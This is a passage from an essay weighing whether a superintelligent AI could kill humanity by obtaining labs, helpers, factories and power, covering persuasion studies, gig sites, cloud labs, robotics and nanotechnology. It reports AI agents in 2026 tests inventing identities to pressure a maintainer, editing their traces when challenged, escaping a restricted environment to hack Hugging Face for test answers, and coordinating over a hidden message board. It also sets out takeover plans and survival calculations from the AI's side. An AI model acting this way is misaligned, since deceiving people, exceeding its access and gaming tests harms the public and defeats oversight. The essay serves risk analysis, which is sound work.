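Amodei has changed little of this since. In January 2026 he repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that his company now aims to make life sciences research and development ten times faster and has opened its own laboratories. This suggests that the company doesn't expect computation alone to be enough. In May 2026 NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* still described the gap between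 what AI can compute and what laboratories can carry out as a significant constraint.

He now sounds more optimistic about clinical trials. In the 2024 essay he wrote that a drug which works very well might get through trials in about a year, but in a later interview with Patel he suggested that trials in general might take one year as AIs get better at designing drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replied that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is drugs for osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Tests in rats predict these drugs' effects so well that 83.7% of the final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. The trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough patients to break a bone.

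Teslo's point about rare events would apply to an attacker, although much of what slows medicine down would not. If something happens in one case out of 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A better mind might predict the rare cases if it knew their causes, but otherwise it would have to observe a great many cases. This problem would be severe for an AI whose plan had to work without exception.

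If Amodei's tenfold speedup applied to *Contra EY*'s 30 years, an AI would need about three years. That is far longer than the week in Yudkowsky's early story, but still too short to be reassuring. Amodei's estimate also assumes that people let the AI direct laboratories and equipment openly. One reader of *Contra EY* thought that a need for secrecy might slow an AI down considerably. Another expected a smart enough system to think of innocent-looking experiments that would give it the data it needed, preferably while also benefiting humanity. People would then have good reason to run those experiments quickly.

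## What could it obtain through a network connection?

A program on a server can't pour, weigh or measure the materials in an experiment. People who think a superintelligence could kill everyone reply that it wouldn't have to do this work itself, because most people are online, and so are banks, laboratories and the computers that run factories. An AI with an internet connection could try to get help by persuading, paying or deceiving people, or by breaking into computers. AI systems tried all four in 2026, on a small scale and mostly during tests.

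### Winning an argument

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders in a set of experiments in Britain, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the statement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of participants who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

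The human persuaders were skilled and had reason to try hard. One group was the top tenth or so of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. Another was made up of 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the statements that every group argued for, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The best performers in these groups won up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

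| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points. The lead in the last row comes from one experiment alone, so the two figures in that row add up to slightly more than that. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI systems still shifted agreement more.

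Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its average message had 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So these systems won by supplying more material, true or false, and there is little sign that they had found an unusual way to influence people. A superintelligence might find one, but we can't tell from these experiments.

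In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either an AI or a canvasser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the donors' group received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the appeals, neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

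### From a donor to an accomplice

A participant who gave 21 pence more lost very little, did it once, and helped a charity that few people object to. Someone who knowingly helped to build a weapon would have to take a serious risk, keep working for months, and hide it from family and colleagues. They would also have time to reconsider and hear other opinions. In the experiments, nobody argued the other side, and the participants had volunteered for a paid study. An AI could talk to an accomplice every day, which might keep the effect from fading, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations.

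However, an attacker doesn't need to persuade an average person. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists who made chemical weapons, and its members used one on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Willing helpers evidently exist, but they are difficult to find quietly. If one person in 100,000 would agree, an AI that asked a million people would find about ten helpers, but any of the rest might report it. A superintelligence could presumably choose much better whom to approach, but it would have to judge strangers by what they had revealed online.

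The accomplices would then have to stay silent. If each of 20 accomplices has an independent 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is 36%. At 99% each, it is 82%. An AI in constant contact with every accomplice might improve these odds by noticing when one began to waver, but each extra person still adds some risk.

### Paying strangers

People who don't know what a project is for can help with it without being persuaded that it is a good idea. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hire people for physical work. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

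Documented cases like this are rare. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through software channels instead of the website, although a person may have been behind any of them. The median price was $25 per worker. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers, and the median listing drew 29 applications, but little work seems to have followed: the site marked 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker as having filled the job. A reporter who spent two days looking for work this way earned nothing, according to the full title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

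Three months later the market still looked small. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 genuine task listings on 31 May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Two rival sites were almost empty. Just under half of the tasks required physical action. Only 72 listings were labelled as having an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. Both studies counted advertisements and did not track whether anyone finished the jobs.

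Plenty of people were willing to work, but there were too few serious jobs. The site's safeguards were poor. Mehta and Deshkumar found advertisements for identity fraud and other abuse, and no screening of what people posted. They wrote seven simple rules that would have caught 52 listings with one false alarm. The site labelled the employer as "human" on all 99 listings that came through software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether they were dealing with a machine.

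Better filters might still miss a harmful project if someone divided it into harmless-looking tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore argues that filters need to consider how tasks combine. Dividing the work would also cause the AI problems. A worker who doesn't know what a part is for can't notice that it is wrong, and somebody has to put the parts together, which makes their purpose easier to guess. Strangers can carry a parcel or photograph a building for $25, but most have no specialised skills or equipment.

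Money may be one of the easier things for an AI to get. It could earn money through remote work or steal it over a network, where huge thefts are possible. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. An AI with that much money could hire specialists and pay for equipment. It couldn't buy things that nobody sells, and sellers of dangerous or regulated goods are supposed to check who is buying.

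### Laboratories for hire

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. An AI that rented one would move from level 3 to level 4 without having to persuade or deceive anyone, at least if the laboratory accepted orders from anyone who paid.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that outside scientists can hire only a handful of cloud laboratories. A 2025 report from RAND, an American research institute, identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide, but the post suggests that most of them serve only their owners. One provider's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. A new customer has to adapt each experiment to the laboratory's software and machines, usually with help from its staff, who ask what the work is for.

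According to the forum post, even GPT-5's protein experiments needed engineers at Ginkgo Bioworks to adjust ingredients by hand. The post also says that cloud laboratories suit large numbers of similar tests, as in that project, but are often not worth the trouble for a small, unusual job.

The post recommends that laboratories screen the DNA and the procedures in each request and check who their customers are. It also calls for common rules, so that a customer refused by one laboratory can't go to another. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that cloud laboratories make international export controls harder to apply. The forum post identifies contract research companies, where people do the experiments, as a greater concern than cloud laboratories because these companies are better suited to unusual work.

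High prices and awkward questions would discourage an amateur much more than a superintelligence. An AI with money could pose as a small biotechnology company, since many honest companies order the same kinds of test. It could then use a real laboratory, which would remove much of the difficulty described in the earlier sections. The laboratory would still be limited by its equipment and staff, and an unusual series of orders would leave records that somebody might read.

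### Lying to people

Deception, such as posing as a company, can be very profitable. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were computer-generated imitations of colleagues. People planned that fraud and used AI as a tool.

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive strangers without anyone telling them to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave seven models a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

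In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

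AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual test conditions. It doesn't yet know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led agents to think the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. But the attempts went on from 25 to 28 July before AISI's security team noticed odd network traffic. AISI writes that several attempts came close to succeeding and failed only because people were alert.

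A superintelligence would lie more convincingly than a human, and could get whatever a person would hand over if the story were true, such as a password, a payment or a few weeks of laboratory work. The story would have to hold up for as long as the AI needed the person. A maintainer who reads code sees only text, which an AI can make look however it likes, but a technician who handles a physical product can also weigh it, test it or show it to a colleague. The AI couldn't change the result, though it could prepare an explanation for what the technician might find.

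### Breaking into computers

An AI that breaks into a computer doesn't need the owner's agreement. The clearest example also dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced some of their usual restraints and given them no direct access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, got onto the internet anyway. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took answers to the test from its database. Along the way, they exploited previously unreported software flaws and got into four accounts on other services. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes an independent analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which focuses on how the agents used a secret message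 board to work together.

The commenter on *against intelligence* predicted that a superintelligence could find unknown software flaws and use them to break into other people's systems. Models well short of superintelligence have now done so, which settles part of an early argument in the dispute. They also got from a restricted environment to the open internet, which is the kind of climbing between access levels that critics doubted. However, the environment had a connection for installing software, so the models did not start at level 1.

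The essay's author had replied that defences would improve too, and the incident partly supports that reply. Hugging Face's security team, using its own AI agents, limited the damage by detecting and stopping the intruders, but the models had already obtained data they had no right to.

An intruder could use stolen accounts and computing power. It could also steal unpublished records of failed experiments, which could let it skip some experiments of its own. But the models in this case got nothing that could make or move a physical object. They were looking for test answers, so the incident doesn't show how much more they could have done with a different goal.

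Hackers can cause physical effects. In December 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. Keeping a machine running is harder than stopping it with a few commands, because it takes fuel, spare parts and people to make repairs. An intruder that wanted a factory to make something new would also have to get it retooled in view of the staff.

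### Skills that take practice

An AI that had found helpers and a laboratory would still depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions leave out. A cook can follow a bread recipe exactly and still get a flat loaf, because the recipe doesn't convey how the dough should feel. Laboratory work requires many similar judgements.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether advice from AI could make up for a lack of this skill. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI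 models from the middle of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers then combined the results from every task and estimated that AI help made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a modest disadvantage to more than a doubling. People with AI help also tended to get further before they failed.

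The AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements. AI help made a clearer difference to biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI help raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

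The trial can't show what a superintelligence could do. Its models were more than a year old by late 2026, and a much better AI wouldn't make the mistake of recommending the wrong materials. More importantly, the participants were novices. An AI with money could employ people who had practised the techniques for years, so it would only have to supply the ideas. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues gave the participants a laboratory and supplies, and nobody had to hide what they were doing.

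Historians have studied how much tacit knowledge mattered in government weapons programmes, which had experts and far more money than any student. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapon designers for a 1995 article, "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons". They concluded that designers relied so heavily on judgement learned from colleagues and tests that the world could partly lose the ability to make such weapons if people stopped designing them. They also pointed out that later programmes generally took longer than the American one, even though everyone knew by then that a bomb would work. The Soviet Union needed four years after the war, despite detailed information from spies. Britain needed almost six from its decision to build a bomb, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. A lack of tacit knowledge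 can explain only part of the time these programmes took, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley came to a similar conclusion about biological weapons in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She argued that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, among others, struggled to turn expertise into working weapons because teams held the necessary knowledge collectively and it was hard to convey in writing. Secrecy made this worse by keeping specialists from learning from one another. An AI that hid its purpose from its helpers would face the same problem, but it could partly get around it by watching every team through cameras and passing lessons between them without letting them meet.

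Watching experts doesn't help if they don't know why their method works. In the 2000s American engineers tried to make a classified material for nuclear warheads that the country had last produced in the 1980s. They rebuilt the old process, but the material came out wrong. They discovered that the original workers had relied on an impurity without realising it, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. An AI that had every surviving record and could phone every retired worker would have had good reason to suspect an impurity, but someone would still have had to make a batch and test it.

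## Could it do without human-run mines, factories and power stations?

An AI that planned to kill everyone might need factories to make the weapon, and it would need power stations and spare parts to keep its own computers running once the people who operate them were dead. Before the attack, it could buy from a working human economy. Afterwards, it would have to do without any human-run industry it hadn't replaced.

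### Three physicists and no plutonium

In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb using only public sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two later left. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of other countries would get the bomb.

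The National Security Archive (2025) recounts from declassified records that the work was supposed to last a year and took about three. The team could communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. The physicists finished a design that they considered credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without one. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, told them afterwards that their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Others at the laboratory had doubts, and according to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers wrote that Livermore's own computer codes, which the team had not been allowed to use, gave different results. Censors have removed most of the details.

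The experiment supports the view that clever people with a good library can accomplish a lot. The three had an advantage over the wartime designers because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They were also unusually able, and Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it.

But they finished with only a design on paper, and a bomb also needs nuclear material. The project estimated that producing plutonium would be the major expense. The plant would cost about $60 million, roughly $600 million in today's money, and another $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The design had taken about three person-years of work, less than the plant's staff would do in a week. A superintelligence might have produced a better design in an afternoon, but it would still have needed the plant. Physics and computers have improved enormously in the sixty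 years since, yet the National Security Archive writes that access to nuclear material remains the main barrier to the spread of these weapons.

An AI's need for human-run industry protects us only from weapons that require something scarce. *Contra EY* mentions that an AI might trick a government into launching the weapons it already has, which would require no new industry. Yudkowsky's microscopic machines would avoid the problem by copying themselves from common materials, if anyone could make the first one.

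### Taking over a factory

*Contra EY* quotes a reader who argues that an AI could not simply hack a factory and set it to making something else, as often happens in stories about rogue AIs. Even a highly automated plant makes a fixed set of products, and people have to alter the machinery before it can make anything different. People also load the raw materials, move half-finished goods from one automated line to the next, and test or assemble the final product. 3D printers are only partly an exception, because they can handle only certain shapes and materials, and they usually make parts that somebody has to clean up and bolt together.

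To work without people, an AI would therefore first need a new kind of factory that it could rearrange completely over a network. The reader doubts that anyone could build such a factory in advance, because engineers design a product before they design the tools to make it.

Production also takes time. Even with all the specialised machinery in place, a new chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks from raw material to finished product. Finished chips come out every day because the lines run constantly, but the first chip of a new design takes the full time. If an AI needed five versions of a chip, and had to test each before designing the next, production alone would take 70 to 120 weeks. A superintelligence could presumably find a faster process, but it would then need new machines built and installed, because new software alone would not speed up the old ones.

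All this makes it very hard for an AI to seize a factory and run it without people, but it is much less of an obstacle to an AI that places an order. Many small companies own no factory and send drawings to manufacturers that make their products. An AI posing as such a company would get the use of human loaders, testers and assemblers along with the machines. The reader considered this too, and answered that the AI would still have to outbid existing customers, for example by persuading the chipmaker TSMC to make its product instead of Apple's, and then wait for the retooling. These are real obstacles, but they amount to months of delay and a large bill.

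### The pencil and the whole economy

*Contra EY* also borrows an example from Leonard Read's 1958 essay *I, Pencil*. To make a pencil, people have to harvest trees with saws and trucks, carry the wood by rail, and cut, wax and dry it with electricity from a power station. Miners in Sri Lanka dig the graphite, farmers grow castor beans for the lacquer, other miners supply the metal for the band, and the rubber comes by ship from Indonesia. *Contra EY* estimates that the chain employs tens of millions of people, and concludes that an AI that wants to keep existing must first replace them with machines.

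Yet a child can buy a pencil without knowing any of this. While people are alive, an AI could likewise get a great deal from strangers who have no idea what they are contributing to. Once they were dead, it would have to do their work itself. The pencil example exaggerates that work a little, because an economy of machines could do without lacquer and most of what people now make for each other.

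In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that new technology comes out of an enormous collection of existing tools, in which human ingenuity is only one component. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, where people use computers to design the chips for the next, more powerful computers. Intel has improved itself in this way for decades without any explosion, and by Naam's account its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding expects that if a million times as many minds began writing better software tomorrow, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. They would then face the same task as everyone else of enlarging the whole economy.

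Vinding also imagines everybody waking up with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster, and their power stations would produce no more electricity. He estimates that most machines already reach between 15% and 40% of the efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 40% could become at most 2.5 times as efficient, and one at 15% less than seven times as efficient.

I find nothing to dispute in the arithmetic.

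Vinding, though, argues against the idea of sudden runaway growth, and an attacker may not need any growth, since today's economy already makes many dangerous things. His evidence also comes from a world where nearly every new machine needs a human to run it. If AIs could both design and run the machines, the economy might grow in a way that Intel never could.

### After the last engineer

Yudkowsky has written that losing to a superintelligence might be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, replies that both sides can lose a war. It argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's world would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips.

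Electricity would probably fail first. Operators constantly balance supply and demand, and a small fault can spread quickly if nobody responds. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault had disabled the control room's alarms, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Without people to staff the control rooms and deliver fuel, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. Many data centres have diesel generators, but they typically store only enough fuel for a day or two.

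Cooling depends on the same electricity. A hall full of AI chips can overheat within minutes if the cooling stops, so the computers would have to shut down even if they still had power. A site with its own solar panels or hydroelectric dam could run longer, until a pump or fan wore out. A technician can replace these cheap parts quickly, but replacing them requires physical work.

The chips would last longest. According to AI Impacts, a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, lasts about five to seven years. Replacing GPUs would be the hardest job, because each step of their manufacture depends on a few companies scattered around the world, and much of the knowledge is in their engineers' heads.

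The order of these failures helps the AI, because the easiest things to replace fail first. If it could run on 1,000 GPUs, it would need somewhat over a megawatt, including cooling. A modest solar park with batteries could supply that, and solar panels commonly last 25 years. If the AI had also stored several thousand spare GPUs, it might have decades to rebuild a chip industry. At the start, it would need only enough robots to change parts and clean panels. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could run on so little hardware, and spare parts also deteriorate in storage. Still, one reader reasonably complained that the AI Impacts post overlooks partial remedies because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side.

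AI Impacts raises a good objection to any such plan, which is that the AI's future would depend on skills it had never tested. Tacit knowledge matters most in work like making chips from dead engineers' notes.

### Waiting, keeping people, or not caring

An AI that wanted to survive could wait until it had tested those skills. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks people would notice, because an AI running its own chip plant is much easier to detect than an AI lying about its goals. That would be true of a secret plant, but if companies were already paying AIs to run chip plants and power grids, the AI could practise openly and appear to be doing ordinary business.

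Waiting also has risks for the AI, since people might discover its intentions or replace it with a newer system. If the combined chance of these were 5% a year, the AI would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 20% a year, it would have an 11% chance, and an AI that cared only about surviving might prefer to attack immediately if that gave it a 20% chance of keeping itself running afterwards. Dependence on people therefore deters an AI much less if it expects them to switch it off soon.

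The AI might instead defeat humanity but keep some people alive to do the work until robots could take over, so humans would not be extinct during that time. AI Impacts considers getting these people to cooperate harder than persuading a few chosen helpers, because the AI would need everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries and beliefs. These workers could also sabotage what they were maintaining.

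An AI with no interest in surviving would have no reason to wait until it could do without human-run mines, factories and power stations. AI Impacts notes that the usual explanation for why an AI would kill everyone is that it has long-term goals and wants control of resources, so an AI without such goals has less reason to attack. But some people commit murder and then kill themselves, and AI Impacts does not rule out an AI doing the same. *Contra EY* accepts that such an AI could act sooner, because it could let the supply chains collapse. It would still need a weapon, and the essay argues that any weapon beyond what people can already make would take decades of trial and error. An AI that wanted to survive might also misjudge its chances and kill everyone, and its computers would then stop a few weeks or years later.

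### Robots in 2026

Factories already have plenty of robots, but few could take over from a person, because most are arms that repeat a programmed movement. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. China installed 59% of the new ones, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026), and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Japan's Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, reportedly for up to a month at a time without supervision, but it still relies on people outside the plant for materials and power.

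Humanoid robots are supposed to work in places designed for people, and they are much rarer. Companies shipped about 22,000 in the first half of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier, and *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports what buyers used them for:

| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Producing data and research | 27% | 5,900 |
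| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

These figures come from Counterpoint Research. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a different estimate of 19,100 robots, more than 70% of them for "industrial and commercial" use. That category may well include shop guides and performers, so the two estimates need not conflict. Manufacturers also disagree about what to count. Unitree, which mainly sells legged robots, objects to counting its competitor AgiBot's wheeled robots.

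Some humanoid robots work in factories. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) describes groups of them on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. By the end of September, shipments for the year had passed 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint still classed the robots' use in factories and warehouses as proof of concept, and it expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Even if all 38,000 had gone to factories, there would have been only about one for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide.

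AgiBot, a humanoid robot company, warned that building a working prototype is a completely different challenge from setting up supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). An AI on its own would have to manage all of these. With the robots that existed in 2026, it could not have come close to maintaining the world's power stations and chip plants.

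### How fast could machines build more machines?

The number of robots could rise very quickly once AIs were good enough to control them. Damon Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AIs able to do all the mental work people do could also operate machinery, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. In his view, robots have been held back by the lack of a competent controller. If a $30,000 robot replaced a worker who cost $30 an hour, it would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work day and night.

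Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to estimate how fast an economy could grow if it manufactured robots to do its work. At present there is little point in building many more factories, because nobody would be available to work in them. An economy that could make its own workers could put most of its output into further growth. Binder calculates that it could double its physical output about once a year with the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions. The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy has few suitable robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

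Better technology might be faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from Binder's series of technical essays, estimates how soon a solar power system could produce enough energy to build a copy of itself. For a design with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, this takes about 10.4 days. If all the energy goes into building more, the system needs at least about 69% of that time to double, or about a week. Smelters and factories also take energy to build, which raises the minimum to 13 days, and construction and processing delays raise it to 16. Across four designs, Binder gets doubling times of about ten days to a month.

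The estimate assumes most of what an AI would lack at the start, including unlimited robot labour and decades of engineering advances. The solar panels are thin plastic sheets that need to last only a year, and they use perovskite cells, which nobody yet manufactures on the necessary scale. One battery material would have to last a year and has worked for hundreds of hours in tests. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them.

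The estimate also covers only the power supply, and Binder writes that robots and chips might well hold the economy back more. Chips could do so because they take time to make. If the grid doubled every 16 days and a chip took 14 weeks to make, the grid would grow to about 70 times its size while the chip was in production. Chip plants would have to start production for an economy about 70 times as large as the current one, or the robots would run out of chips.

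*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, identified only one public attempt to work out how quickly AIs could build a particular technology, Binder's energy study. There are therefore few other estimates to compare with his. The person who introduced a podcast about his work, made by the research group Forethought, thought the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is.

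### The last human task

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that people will do the physical work at first, under the direction of AIs, before robots take over. It estimates that this first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. An AI that killed everyone during that stage would lose its workforce.

Binder argues that a few jobs that only people can do would not limit growth for long. If machines took over 19 tasks out of 20, people could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This argument assumes that people are still alive to do the work. If the remaining task were repairing chipmaking machines, a 95% automated economy could boom for years, then slowly run down after its last human technician died. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would have to wait until machines could do the last essential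 task, or be confident of learning it before its spare parts ran out.

How long that takes depends largely on people. Smart Analytics Global, the firm behind the lower count of humanoids, expects half a million to be shipped a year by 2030, while Binder thinks an investment boom could produce tens of millions of robots within a few years of AIs becoming good enough. Companies would pay for this automation because it is profitable, so an AI would not need to build a hidden economy. Governments could slow this by keeping people in essential jobs at power stations and chip plants, although Binder expects any country that did so to fall behind its rivals. The AI's dependence on human industry could delay an attack by many years, but each plant that people learn to run without human workers shortens the delay.

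## Does the plan of mail-order proteins and microscopic machines hold up?

An AI with machines that could copy themselves using air and sunlight would not have to wait for people to automate the power stations and chip plants. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, describes how a superintelligence might get such machines. It gets access to the internet and emails orders to companies that make proteins. It then pays or persuades somebody who doesn't know the customer is an AI to mix the products. The mixture forms a primitive microscopic factory, which builds better machines. These multiply, spread worldwide through the atmosphere, enter people's bodies unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

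The first half of the plan closely resembles the mail-order story that Kelly rejected in 2008. The second half makes the plan a good test case because it is supposed to kill every human and leave the AI with its own industry.

### What "lower bound" means

Yudkowsky calls the plan his "lower-bound model", by which he means that a superintelligence could do at least this well. He isn't predicting that an AI would use this plan, since it would do so only if it found nothing better.

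Yudkowsky's plan is meant as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If the plan is feasible, a superintelligence could kill everyone by this method or a better one, so arguing about which it would choose is pointless. If the plan isn't feasible, his claim loses its main concrete support but could still be true. Similarly, if a club player finds a forced checkmate in three moves, a grandmaster in the same position must be winning too. If the club player has overlooked a defence, the analysis no longer shows anything about the grandmaster's chances, which may still be excellent.

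*AGI Ruin* mentions other dangerous possibilities, such as an AI that builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers. Yudkowsky writes that he usually gives microscopic machines as his example because others have analysed in some detail what physics would allow such machines to do. Most of that analysis comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler.

### Drexler and Smalley

In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed that people who could design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery, which could then build other things with every atom in its intended place. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he calculated how molecular-scale gears, motors and computers might perform. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, he later described the mature technology as a roughly desktop-sized factory that would take in simple molecules. Vast numbers of tiny devices would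 bring the molecules together in controlled positions to build whatever a data file specified.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the appeal of Drexler's method by comparing ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks and hoping the right ones stick together. His method would be more like placing each brick by hand.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought that no such hand could exist. He gave two reasons in a 2001 *Scientific American* article. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and a machine that controlled all of them would need more fingers than could fit around the reaction, since the fingers are made of atoms too. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He called the second problem sticky fingers, because an atom may stay bonded to the finger carrying it.

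Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) and ribosomes (which assemble proteins in cells) do precise chemistry without them, by holding molecules so that the intended reaction is much more likely than any other. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley replied that this kind of chemistry takes place in water, and that living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his factories would push reactive molecules together mechanically, without enzymes or water.

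Ribosomes show that a machine can build to a molecular plan without fingers, so Smalley had not proved Drexler's general idea impossible. But ribosomes make only proteins, so they are weak evidence that a dry machine could do the same with diamond.

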